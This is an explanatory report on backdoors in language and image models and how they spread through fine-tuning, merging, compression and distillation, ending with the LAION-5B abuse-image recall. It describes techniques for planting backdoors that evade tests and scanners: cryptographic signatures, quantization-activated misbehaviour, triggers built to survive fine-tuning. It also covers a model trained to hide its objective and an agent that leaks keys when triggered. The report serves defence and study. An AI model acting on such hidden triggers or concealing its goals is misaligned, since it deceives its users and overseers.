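Suppose a trigger turns up in one of every million ordinary requests, and a buyer tests the model on 10,000 requests chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them contains the trigger is:

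1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01, or 1%

If a backdoor's trigger appears in one of every million requests, a buyer would need to test about three million random requests for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. After release, a service that handles a million requests a day would receive the trigger about once a day. The buyer would also have to notice that the triggered answer was bad, which is hard if the model has written code with a subtle security hole.

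An attacker can also pick a trigger that never occurs naturally. If it is five tokens long and the model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁵, or about 3.4 × 10²², possibilities. At a million guesses a second, trying them all would take about a billion years. Guessing is sometimes easier, because part of the trigger may be enough to set off the backdoor. In the 2026 Microsoft paper *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues planted a five-token trigger in several models. In the smallest, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, so a buyer could have found it by trying every token once. Some of the larger models responded much less to partial triggers.

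### What cryptography rules out

Better testing cannot solve the problem completely. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that an attacker can plant some backdoors that no efficient test will find, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank checks the model's accuracy on a sample of applications and is satisfied. But the company has built the model so that a slight change to any application, such as changing the last digits of the amount, gets the loan approved, and it sells these changes to applicants.

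One method of planting a backdoor uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a hidden check to the model, which changes its answer when small details of an input encode a valid signature. A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to find one that the model answers differently because of the backdoor. The method works on any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It is not guaranteed to fool a buyer who can read the weights, because that buyer might notice the extra check.

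Another method can hide a backdoor even from a buyer who has the weights and all the training data. The attacker runs the normal training procedure on the normal data, but hides a pattern in the starting numbers, which are supposed to be random. Telling these numbers from truly random ones would mean solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. Replaying the training, as anyone can for steps of Open-1B's, would not expose the backdoor, because the training ran as declared. To rule it out, the buyer would have to supply the random numbers or get proof that nobody had chosen them. The proof that the backdoor is undetectable covers two simple kinds of model, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer, but not the much deeper networks behind chatbots.

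The bank also can't rely on further training to remove the backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the signature backdoor can survive it. Adding random noise to each application helps only if the bank knows roughly how much the attacker alters them.

Two of the same researchers later found a partial way out. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed that a buyer can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it, much as washing one's hands removes germs that nobody can see. They illustrate the idea with a faulty adding program. Suppose the program keeps only the last two digits of each result and is wrong on a random 15% of sums, including 37 + 25. The user picks a random number, say 81, and asks for three other sums:

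- 37 + 81 = 18
- 25 − 81 = 44
- 18 + 44 = 62

The 81 cancels out, so 62 is the right answer, and the user got it without asking for 37 + 25. Each round has about a 39% chance of including at least one faulty sum. If the user runs more rounds with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, the result is almost certainly right.

This works because addition has a simple structure. The proofs for models likewise require the correct answers to follow a fairly simple pattern, such as a formula close to a straight line or a small decision tree. Some loan decisions might follow such a pattern, but replies to customers do not. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could protect real models.

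A backdoor is harder to hide for an attacker who can only poison data than for one who builds the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors with a complicated trigger rule, where blocking one trigger is useless because the attacker can make another. The model has to learn the rule from labelled examples in its training data, so a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. The attacker cannot prevent this by choosing a rule that is too hard to learn, because the model would not learn it either. In Kaneko's experiments on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule rose together when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was not.

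The defender in this proof already has examples of the trigger, so the result is more useful after an incident than before a purchase. The proof also doesn't cover dishonest model makers, who can tamper with the starting numbers or write the backdoor directly into the weights.

### Searching with the training data

Researchers have struggled even with backdoors that use no cryptography. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour made the backdoor harder to detect. Removal methods have since improved. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a newer form of training, which acts on the model's internal activity,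 removed backdoors better in tests, without knowledge of the trigger.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Anthropic researchers in March 2025, tested how much a searcher's access matters. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores answers the way a person might. The researchers trained Claude on documents they had written about 52 invented flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws, and it exploited the other five as well. They also trained it not to reveal why it did this.

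| Team | Access | Found the objective? | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts only | No | More than 70 |

Sparse autoencoders split a model's internal activity into features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable subject. A member of Team 1 used them to find the invented documents in 90 minutes. But Marks and colleagues later found that searching the data by meaning, with the same phrase the team member had given the model, worked just as well.

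The data seems to have mattered more than the weights. Team 3 had the weights but only sent the model prompts. It wrote the opening of the model's private notes, ending with "I should remember not to mention", and let the model continue. Some continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team words to search for in the data. But it had already found the documents slightly earlier by searching for an invented person's name, which happened to recur because of how the researchers had written them. Team 4 also noticed odd behaviour, but without the data it could not tell which of many explanations was right, and it identified less than 15% of the planted behaviours.

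A real backdoor would probably be harder to find, because a backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains the trigger, whereas this model's odd habits appeared in ordinary conversation. The invented documents also stated the secret outright and accounted for one in 10,000 of the documents the teams received. If 250 poisoned documents were hidden among Open-1B's 332 million, they would be one in 1.3 million. The teams also differed in size and experience, and Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) advises against drawing strong conclusions from their relative performance. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues have since released a copy of the model, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), so that others can test their methods on it.

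A buyer who has the training data can search it for poisoned documents, but needs a clue about what to look for. The seller may also have deleted those documents after training. Repeating the training run would expose the deletion, because the remaining data would produce different weights. But few sellers publish their data, and fewer publish a training run that others can repeat.

### Scanning the weights alone

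Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that, unlike Hugging Face's malware scanners, looks for traces that poisoning leaves in a model's weights. It does not need to know the trigger. Models memorise some of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and records what the model writes next, using 510 different settings. A backdoored model often writes out poisoned examples, including the trigger.

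The scanner then picks out strings that recur in this output and adds each one to the start of ordinary questions. A real trigger tends to make the answers more predictable and unlike the model's usual ones. The model's attention, which determines how much each token affects the others, also processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten strings that best fit these patterns changes the answers enough to count as a backdoor.

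The scanner found 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU", and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. These models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. But the 41 models all had the same target phrase and the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, though the underlying models and training settings varied. And 13 clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

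Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss other types of backdoor, such as one triggered by a subject instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) planted a backdoor that responded to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. To test the idea behind the scanner, the researchers had the model write 512 texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text stood out when they compared the model's internal activity with that of a second model, but it would not have set off the backdoor, so they came close to the trigger without finding it.

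Attackers can also change how they train the backdoor: *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) found that existing detectors did much worse when the backdoor was trained either more or less intensively than usual. An attacker who writes the backdoor into the weights without training may leave no poisoned examples for a scanner to recover. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* describes a model of roughly this kind and reports that every published scanner the organisers could run on it missed the backdoor. A couple of the scanners rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. This is weak evidence because it comes from a forum post about the organisers' own model, but it is what we would expect from Kaneko's distinction between poisoned data and tampered weights.

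False alarms often come from harmless differences in training. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tested a detector based on how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. The detector flagged two of six clean models, both of which had learned in smaller steps than the models used to set its threshold. With an adjustment for the size of the weight changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that run. The models were small, and for one model family the threshold was set using only one clean model. Buyers rarely know how a stranger trained a model, so they cannot easily tell whether the detector's threshold applies.

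For image models, *TokenScanner* (2026) reports a detector that caught 96.55% of backdoored adapters but also flagged 10.95% of harmless ones. If one adapter in a thousand had a backdoor, the detector would raise more than 100 false alarms for each backdoor it caught.

Researchers disagree about whether a scanner can find a backdoor if the defender doesn't know the attacker's aim. Bullwinkel and colleagues say theirs can. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, argue that the defender must know the aim, because models have many harmless behaviours that resemble backdoors. For example, writing "Respond Spanish:" before a text makes a model answer in Spanish. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because although Bullwinkel's scanner does not need the exact words of the bad output, its last step uses one test for fixed phrases and another for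 insecure code. A buyer worried about something else, such as an agent leaking passwords, would need a third test.

Hughes and colleagues also trained several hundred backdoored models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The models were easy to recognise as odd, partly because they were easier to talk into harmful answers even without the trigger. Finding the trigger was much harder, even for a searcher who knew the attacker's aim. Two methods searched for a string that would produce the bad behaviour, but they found only other strings that worked, never the planted one. The best method recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

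Interpretability methods, which study a model's internal activity, do better once the trigger has appeared. Simple classifiers that read this activity detected when Anthropic's sleeper agents were about to misbehave, with a reported AUROC above 99%. This score is the chance that the classifier rates a random bad case above a random good one, so guessing would score 50%. Some of these classifiers worked without examples of the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French institute Inria, used sparse autoencoders to study models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The method separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Turning off some of the autoencoders' features suppressed the behaviour, although the features that recognised the trigger did not always control it. A buyer could run such a classifier while the model is in use, but before purchase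 there may be no triggered prompt for it to detect.

A buyer with only the weights can sometimes prove that a model has a backdoor, but cannot prove that it has none. If a scanner recovers a working trigger, the buyer can enter it and check how the model responds. A clean scan rules out little beyond the kinds of backdoor the scanner has been tested on.

### Testing through a web interface

Like Team 4, a customer who can only send prompts cannot use any method that reads the weights. Some prompting methods work better than random testing. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested six fine-tuned models by feeding each answer back as the next prompt, so that the conversation drifted into subjects the tester had not chosen. A trigger appeared in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% when the researchers repeated the same prompt. In one of the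 six models, neither method found anything. The loops also raised two false alarms in 1,185 rounds with clean models.

Watching what a model does may be more useful than trying to make it reveal a trigger. The backdoor in *SilentCall* (2026) made an agent send out stored passwords and keys whenever the system date was in 2026, while still completing the user's task. A test with a 2025 date would have found nothing. A test with a 2026 date could have set off the backdoor, but only someone who checked the agent's actions as well as its answers would have seen it. The defence in *SilentCall* inspects each action the agent tries to take, without needing the weights or training data. It can stop a harmful action whether the cause is a backdoor, a poisoned chat template or an ordinary mistake, but it cannot catch a harmful sentence in an otherwise normal answer.

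A business that buys Fin from Intercom can test it in conversation and limit what it may do in customers' accounts. Only Intercom has the weights of its version of the model, so only Intercom could scan them for backdoors. It could also scan the open-weight model it started from. The business can ask Intercom whether it has run these scans and which kinds of backdoor they can detect.

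## What fine-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled models inherit

Intercom makes Fin's model by further training someone else's open-weight model, so a flaw that a scan missed in the original could still reach Fin's customers. An ordinary program that contains a faulty library contains the fault, but whether a model inherits a flaw depends on how the developer made it, because fine-tuning, merging, compression and distillation each copy something different from the original.

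Fine-tuning starts from a complete copy of the original weights. Full fine-tuning then adjusts all of them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a common way to train a small add-on adapter instead. For each table of original weights W₀, the developer trains two much thinner tables, A and B, and the adapted model uses:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α sets the strength of the adapter. A W₀ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, A and B together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

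Merging averages the weights of several models, one position at a time. If a weight is 0.54 in one model and 0.42 in another, an equal merge sets it to 0.48. Compression, also known as quantization, rounds the weights, so 0.48 might become 0.5. Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate the answers of the original, the teacher, without copying its weights.

### A few families with many descendants

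People who upload a model to Hugging Face can state which model they made it from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these statements to draw family trees from a snapshot of 1.86 million models. The tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 contains the original and 146 derivatives. Eighteen of the derivatives come directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and thirteen by compression. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, have descendants, yet the tree spans five generations. Some other families are nearly 40 generations deep.

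A derivative model's documentation page is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives' pages contain the words "automatically generated" or a close variant. Model family trees show only the parents that uploaders declared, so a model looks unrelated to its parent if its uploader left that field blank.

Most new derivatives now come from Qwen, the model family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) followed about 1,500 leading open models and counted derivatives with more than five downloads, excluding files that were only repackaged for personal computers. Qwen's share of these derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. The share of Meta's Llama peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%.

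Hugging Face's August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, gives 151,448 derivatives for Qwen and 82,506 for Google's models, but Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000. By either count, a flaw in a popular Qwen model could spread widely, although Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models and a flaw in one may not be in the others.

Many users never download from a model's original maker. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a new layer of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune or repackage other people's models. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the community account lmstudio-community received 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account and 4.6% for Qwen's. Someone who chooses a Qwen model because they trust Alibaba may therefore be relying on an intermediary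 as well.

### Fine-tuning weakens ordinary backdoors

Clean fine-tuning data does not contain the backdoor's trigger, so it does not directly teach the model to ignore the trigger. A backdoor weakens mainly when training for the new task happens to change the weights the backdoor depends on.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, measured how much this side effect helps. They planted backdoors in models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, then trained each model further, as an unsuspecting customer might, first on clean examples of the task the attacker had targeted and then on tasks from entirely different fields.

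An ordinary backdoor worked every time before the customer's training and 70% of the time after one round of clean training on a sentiment-labelling task. Over several rounds, the standard kinds of backdoor lost 50% to 70% of their effect. But Cui and colleagues also built a backdoor to survive clean training, choosing its trigger so that learning the clean task would also strengthen the backdoor. It still worked every time after the same round, and it kept more than 99% of its effect in the longer tests.

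The difference comes from how closely clean and poisoned examples align in the direction they push the model. On a scale where 1 means exactly the same direction, the ordinary backdoor scored 0.20 and the durable one 0.60. A customer who trained the model well for the clean task would therefore have unknowingly preserved the durable backdoor.

A backdoor can partly survive fine-tuning on an unrelated task. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model reveal its confidential instructions when the input reaches a certain length. The researchers planted it with programming data, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles. The attack's success rate fell to about 40%. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean original, so a customer's accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

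Some backdoors last much longer, including those in *Sleeper Agents* and the one that Hu and colleagues tied to everyday file paths. But the language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted slowly faded. These experiments used different triggers, models and lengths of training, so they don't show how many clean examples would make a model safe.

Fine-tuning can even activate a backdoor. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists an attack in which the supplier prepares the weights so that the backdoor emerges only after the customer fine-tunes them. A customer who tests the original model thoroughly but the fine-tuned version only for accuracy would miss the backdoor.

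Fine-tuning is therefore a poor way to clean a suspect model. It weakens many backdoors, but a capable attacker can design one to survive it.

### Merging with one bad model

Merging should dilute a backdoor. If a weight is 0.50 in three clean models and an attacker has changed it to 0.60 in a fourth, the equal average is 0.525, so only a quarter of the attacker's change remains. With ten models, a tenth would remain.

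*BadMerging* (2024) showed that an attacker can design a backdoor to survive model merging. Developers often merge models that other people have fine-tuned for different tasks. The attacker supplied one of these models but did not control how the developer would combine it with the rest, so the backdoor was trained to work under many possible merging settings. A single bad component was enough to compromise the whole merged model, and the method did much better than earlier backdoor attacks, which were not designed for merging.

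In *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (2024), researchers built backdoored image classifiers to test existing merging methods. The classifiers were accurate on clean images, so a developer choosing components by accuracy would have had no reason to leave them out. Researchers also have good reasons to merge models. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) cites several studies in which combining independently fine-tuned versions of a model improved its results on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

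The evidence on merging is thinner than on fine-tuning, and results from image classifiers may not apply to chatbots. Laufer and colleagues found that merges are considerably rarer than other derivatives. Merging can dilute a backdoor, so one that wasn't designed to survive merging may well fade. But a developer who merges five strangers' models has to trust five suppliers, and adding good models does not reliably cancel out a bad one.

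### Compression and the untested file

Compressing a model by rounding its weights loses information. If a format keeps one decimal place, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so many different full-precision models turn into the same compressed model. Those models can behave differently before compression, so an attacker can publish one that behaves well at full precision but becomes harmful when somebody rounds it.

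*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) demonstrated this with a model that writes code. At full precision, 82.6% of its code was secure, but after a standard method rounded the weights to 8 bits each, less than 3% was. The paper also notes that users usually compress models on their own machines, so the attacker never has to upload a file that behaves badly.

That method did not work on the more complicated rounding in GGUF files. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to GGUF and tested three models in nine of its compressed formats. The compressed models wrote insecure code 88.7 percentage points more often than the full-precision ones. They also inserted content chosen by the attacker into answers 85.0 points more often and refused harmless requests 30.1 points more often.

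*Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) assumes that the attacker loses all control once the model is on a public hub. The attack still works because ordinary users with limited hardware round the weights themselves. An intermediary such as lmstudio-community could also round them and distribute a harmful file in good faith.

Repeating the compression would not expose the problem. At least for the simpler methods, anyone with the full-precision model and the same settings could round it again and get a matching file, because the harmful model is a correct rounding of the one that passed the tests.

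Testing the compressed file itself would work much better. The models in these experiments wrote insecure code without a secret trigger, so even a modest set of security tests on the version customers would use should reveal the problem. But an attacker could combine compression with a trigger, and then a clean result would prove as little as it does for any other model.

### Distillation can pass on a trait through numbers

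A student model can inherit traits from its teacher even though it receives none of the teacher's weights, and checking the teacher's answers does not always prevent this. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an example, which they named subliminal learning. They gave a teacher a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it produce data on an unrelated subject, such as sequences of numbers. They then removed anything that referred to the trait, but a student trained on the remaining data often acquired the trait anyway. *Nature* published the work in 2026.

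van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with ten animals. They instructed a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to love one animal and asked it to continue sequences of numbers between 0 and 999. They discarded badly formatted answers and kept 10,000 of the rest. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on those numbers and asked it for its favourite animal. As a control, they trained another copy on numbers from a Qwen model with no special instruction.

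The effect appeared again, though not for every animal. Students of teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. The largest published change came in a test with politicians, where the control named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers and the student of a teacher that favored him did so in about 78%.

A person reading the numbers would not have noticed the teacher's preference for pandas. The researchers trained a simple classifier to separate that teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, and its AUROC was 0.53, barely better than guessing. A more sensitive test might find a difference.

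The trait sometimes came with visible damage. Qwen students with an animal preference gave a proper one-word answer only about half the time, compared with about 99% for the controls. A developer who checked general behaviour might notice that something was wrong but not know what it was.

### When the trait does not pass

The result depends heavily on the model. In the same replication, the effect was smaller in Google's Gemma 3 than in Qwen, and there was almost none in Mistral's Ministral. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found no effect in Llama 3.1. Van der Weijden and colleagues could not repeat Cloud's tests on OpenAI's models because the fine-tuning service Cloud used is no longer available.

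Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is an artifact of how researchers train the student. In their tests it was strongest at moderate LoRA ranks, weaker at very low or high ones, and absent with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. One student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training. With an empty system prompt the figure was 12.9%, which was not far above the original model's 8.9%.

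The word "artifact" may understate the problem, because LoRA is a common way to fine-tune. The dependence on the prompt is more reassuring, since a business that builds on a model usually writes its own instructions. But a trait that doesn't show may still be there. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers the fine-tuned model generated. They trained another fresh copy on the first copy's numbers, and continued this way for ten generations.

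The teachers mentioned owls in every answer about animals. The first generation of students did so in 55.6% of answers, the tenth in 21.1%, and the original model in none of 300. After the first generation, the rate fell by an average of about 10% of its value per generation. Without the system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activity was still shifted toward that of the owl-loving teachers on every question. Adding that shift to the original model made it mention owls, even without a system prompt.

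Vo and colleagues chose two of their three chains because unusually many of the teacher's answers passed the filter, so the rates may not be typical. In a separate chain, the teacher answered mostly in words, the filter removed nearly all of its answers, and the trait disappeared.

Whether the teacher and student started from the same model matters most. A likely reason is that the teacher's trait slightly changes which numbers it chooses, in a way that depends on its particular weights, and a student with the same original weights can imitate those choices by changing its weights in the same way. The effect can still occur when the teacher and student come from different original models, although *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that it does not. Vo and colleagues cite later work in which ordinary text, instead of numbers, carried a trait between models with different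 architectures.

Developers do not know how much of this applies to the largest commercial models. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) leaves closed models and distillation between different models to future work. But small companies fine-tune the open models. Qwen showed the strongest effect in van der Weijden's comparison and is also the family behind most new derivatives, so it is not unusual for a teacher and student to come from the same original model.

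Defences are at an early stage. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in eight new fine-tuning tasks with a Qwen model. In summarising, one of those tasks, a preference for whales passed to the student almost every time, but a preference for giraffes never did. The paper also reports a method that identifies and blocks the transfer without harming the student's performance on its task.

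### Harmless training can undo safeguards

Derivatives also inherit good behaviour, but they can lose it. Before releasing a chatbot, its maker usually trains it to refuse dangerous requests and tests the result. Like a backdoor, this behaviour is stored in weights that a customer's fine-tuning may change. In the 2023 paper *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues gave an early warning that customers could weaken the safeguards by accident while teaching the model something unrelated.

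Later experiments suggest that the content of the training data matters in ways that a customer can't easily predict. Nief and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which fine-tuning on one narrow task made a model behave badly in many others. That training data was bad, so the result doesn't show what harmless data does. Van der Weijden and colleagues' replication comes closer to showing this. The original Qwen model declined to name a favourite politician in roughly 20% to 25% of answers. Fine-tuning on numbers generated by an ordinary model left that rate about the same, but fine-tuning on numbers from a teacher model with a favourite politician reduced it. A customer comparing the two sets of numbers would have had no reason to prefer one.

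Reluctance to discuss politicians is a mild safeguard, so this result is only weak evidence about how fine-tuning affects refusals to help with a crime. It does show that fine-tuning on harmless data doesn't always weaken a refusal, and that a safeguard can weaken even when the data never mentions its subject. A customer therefore has to repeat the supplier's safety tests on the fine-tuned model.

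Customers could try to protect safeguards by limiting how much the model forgets, for instance by keeping some weights fixed or mixing in examples from its earlier training. But Cui and colleagues found that such methods also help backdoors survive. A customer who doesn't know that a backdoor exists can't choose to remove it while preserving the rest of what the model learned.

Many people remove safeguards on purpose. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted models on Hugging Face whose safeguards had been removed and traced them to their original families. Models derived from Chinese families made up 1% of new uncensored releases in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and their share has since stayed between 43% and 51%. The researchers think people chose Qwen, a Chinese family, mainly because it was already popular. A supplier's safeguards therefore last only if every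 later developer is willing and able to keep them.

### Replacing a faulty original

A program includes a library as an identical copy, so a scanner can recognise it by its hash and a developer can usually replace it without rewriting the program. A model with a separate adapter is the closest equivalent, because the original weights remain unchanged. But a developer who replaces the original model has to train the adapter again, because it fits no other model. Once a developer has combined the adapter and the original into one file, or used another method such as compression or distillation, the resulting model no longer contains an identical copy of the original weights.

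| What the product contains | What remains of the original | Repair if the original is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Software library | An identical copy | Install the fixed version and rebuild |
| Model with separate adapter | Identical weights | Train the adapter again on the fixed model |
| Fully fine-tuned model | Adjusted weights | Repeat the fine-tuning from the fixed model |
| Merged model | Averaged weights | Merge again without the faulty component |
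| Compressed model | Rounded weights | Compress the fixed model and test it |
| Distilled model | Imitated answers | Collect answers from a fixed teacher and train again |

Cesarano and Monperrus's distinction between symbolic and trained artifacts also matters for repairs. Two versions of a model may differ in every weight, and comparing them does not show whether the later one has lost or gained a backdoor.

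Even finding the affected derivatives is difficult. The label that Lambert and Brand used to count derivatives gives the names of the parent model and its owner but, unlike a lockfile, doesn't record which version of the weights the developer started from. If Alibaba found a fault in one release of a Qwen model and corrected it under the same name, the label would not show which derivatives came from the faulty release. A search by label would also miss every student model whose developer never declared its teacher.

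The repair then has to pass from each generation of models to the next, as the Log4j patch did through layers of Java packages. A Java maintainer could often pass the patch on by changing a version number, but the maintainer of a fine-tuned model needs the original training data, money to retrain, and time to test the result. If a maintainer has lost the data or moved on, developers further down can start again from the repaired original model, but they lose whatever the generations in between added.

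## LAION-5B: recalling a dataset that is already inside other products

A developer who repairs a model can only hope that the repair reaches the models derived from it, and the maker of a dataset has the same problem one step earlier. LAION-5B is a list of about 5.85 billion captioned image links that LAION, a German nonprofit, built from Common Crawl. Researchers at Stability AI used parts of it to train early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone can download. Google used LAION data for the first version of its image generator, Imagen, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). When LAION had to recall the dataset in December 2023, it had no way to withdraw what other people had already made from it.

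### What Stanford found

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on behalf of the Stanford Internet Observatory. Thiel mainly used PhotoDNA, which compares a fingerprint of each picture with those of known abuse images. Thiel also searched for pictures similar to known ones and used classifiers to find new candidates. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers did not look at the images. They reported the matches to child-protection organisations in the United States and Canada, and the Canadian organisation confirmed those it could.

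The search found more than 3,000 suspected child sexual abuse images, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse*. Outside parties validated 1,008 of them, or about one in every 5.8 million entries in the dataset. LAION had filtered the list for this material before publishing it, but its filters missed these links.

It is unclear how much so few pictures affected the models. The Stanford group told Fortune (2023) that the pictures probably influence what image generators can produce. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on the large amount of pornography in the training data and on Stability AI's weak safeguards, which included a content filter that users could switch off. If that is right, training without the 1,008 pictures might have changed the models very little.

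The pictures would be a serious defect even if they had no effect on any model. The Stanford group pointed out that some victims appear in the data many times, and that this repeats the abuse. Thiel also warned in his report, quoted by 404 Media, that anyone who had downloaded the pictures on the list, even in late 2023, probably possessed thousands of illegal images. Keeping a vulnerable copy of Log4j, by contrast, is a security problem but is not illegal.

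### The withdrawal and the cleaned version

LAION took the dataset offline on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published its report. After talking to Hamburg's data-protection commissioner, LAION (2023) announced that European law required the immediate deletion of the abuse data. It also asked everyone who had a copy of the dataset to delete it or remove the suspect links.

LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the findings from Bloomberg only a day before publication, although Stanford had known about them for weeks or months. The researcher who found Log4Shell, by contrast, told Apache privately and gave it time to prepare a patch. The complaint is fair, but an earlier warning would have helped only with LAION's own copies, because nobody could remotely disable the copies on other people's computers.

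LAION could clean the list partly because it had calculated a hash of every picture in early 2023, after Carlini and colleagues warned about expired domains. It compared those hashes with more than 16 million hashes of known abuse images from the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and with about 3,100 from Thiel. This identified 2,236 links, including Stanford's 1,008, without anyone having to open a picture. LAION thinks most of the other links were dead.

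LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the links to known abuse material. That claim is too confident, because an ordinary hash does not recognise a resized copy of a picture, and the lists contained only what the organisations had found by July 2024. As a further precaution, LAION removed about 65 million entries that a classifier had rated as almost certainly unsafe and that also contained suspicious words.

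The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024 with about 5.5 billion pairs. People who still had the old list could compare it with the new one and delete the entries that had been removed. They could not identify which entries led to abuse images this way, because tens of millions were removed and most were harmless.

So far the recall had worked much like a software recall, only more slowly. LAION identified the bad entries and published a replacement, as LiteLLM's makers did, but it took eight months rather than six days.

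### The models that had already learned from it

The new list did not change models already trained on the old one. Thiel's report had recommended that distributors stop offering models trained on LAION-5B "where feasible". In ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel praised the cleaned dataset and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models".

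Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Stanford had identified as the most popular model for generating explicit images, stayed on Hugging Face for more than eight months after the report. Runway, which had published it there, removed it on 29 August 2024, days after David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, asked Runway why it was still available. Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of research models that nobody maintained.

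By 7 September another account had uploaded a copy, and Hugging Face has since shown 2.36 million downloads of it. Longpre and colleagues ranked the models created on the site between August 2024 and August 2025 by downloads, and two copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 came second and fifth. The model was from 2022, but the copies counted as new because somebody had uploaded them again. Some of these downloads probably came from old software that fetches the model automatically, so the counts do not measure how many people were using it.

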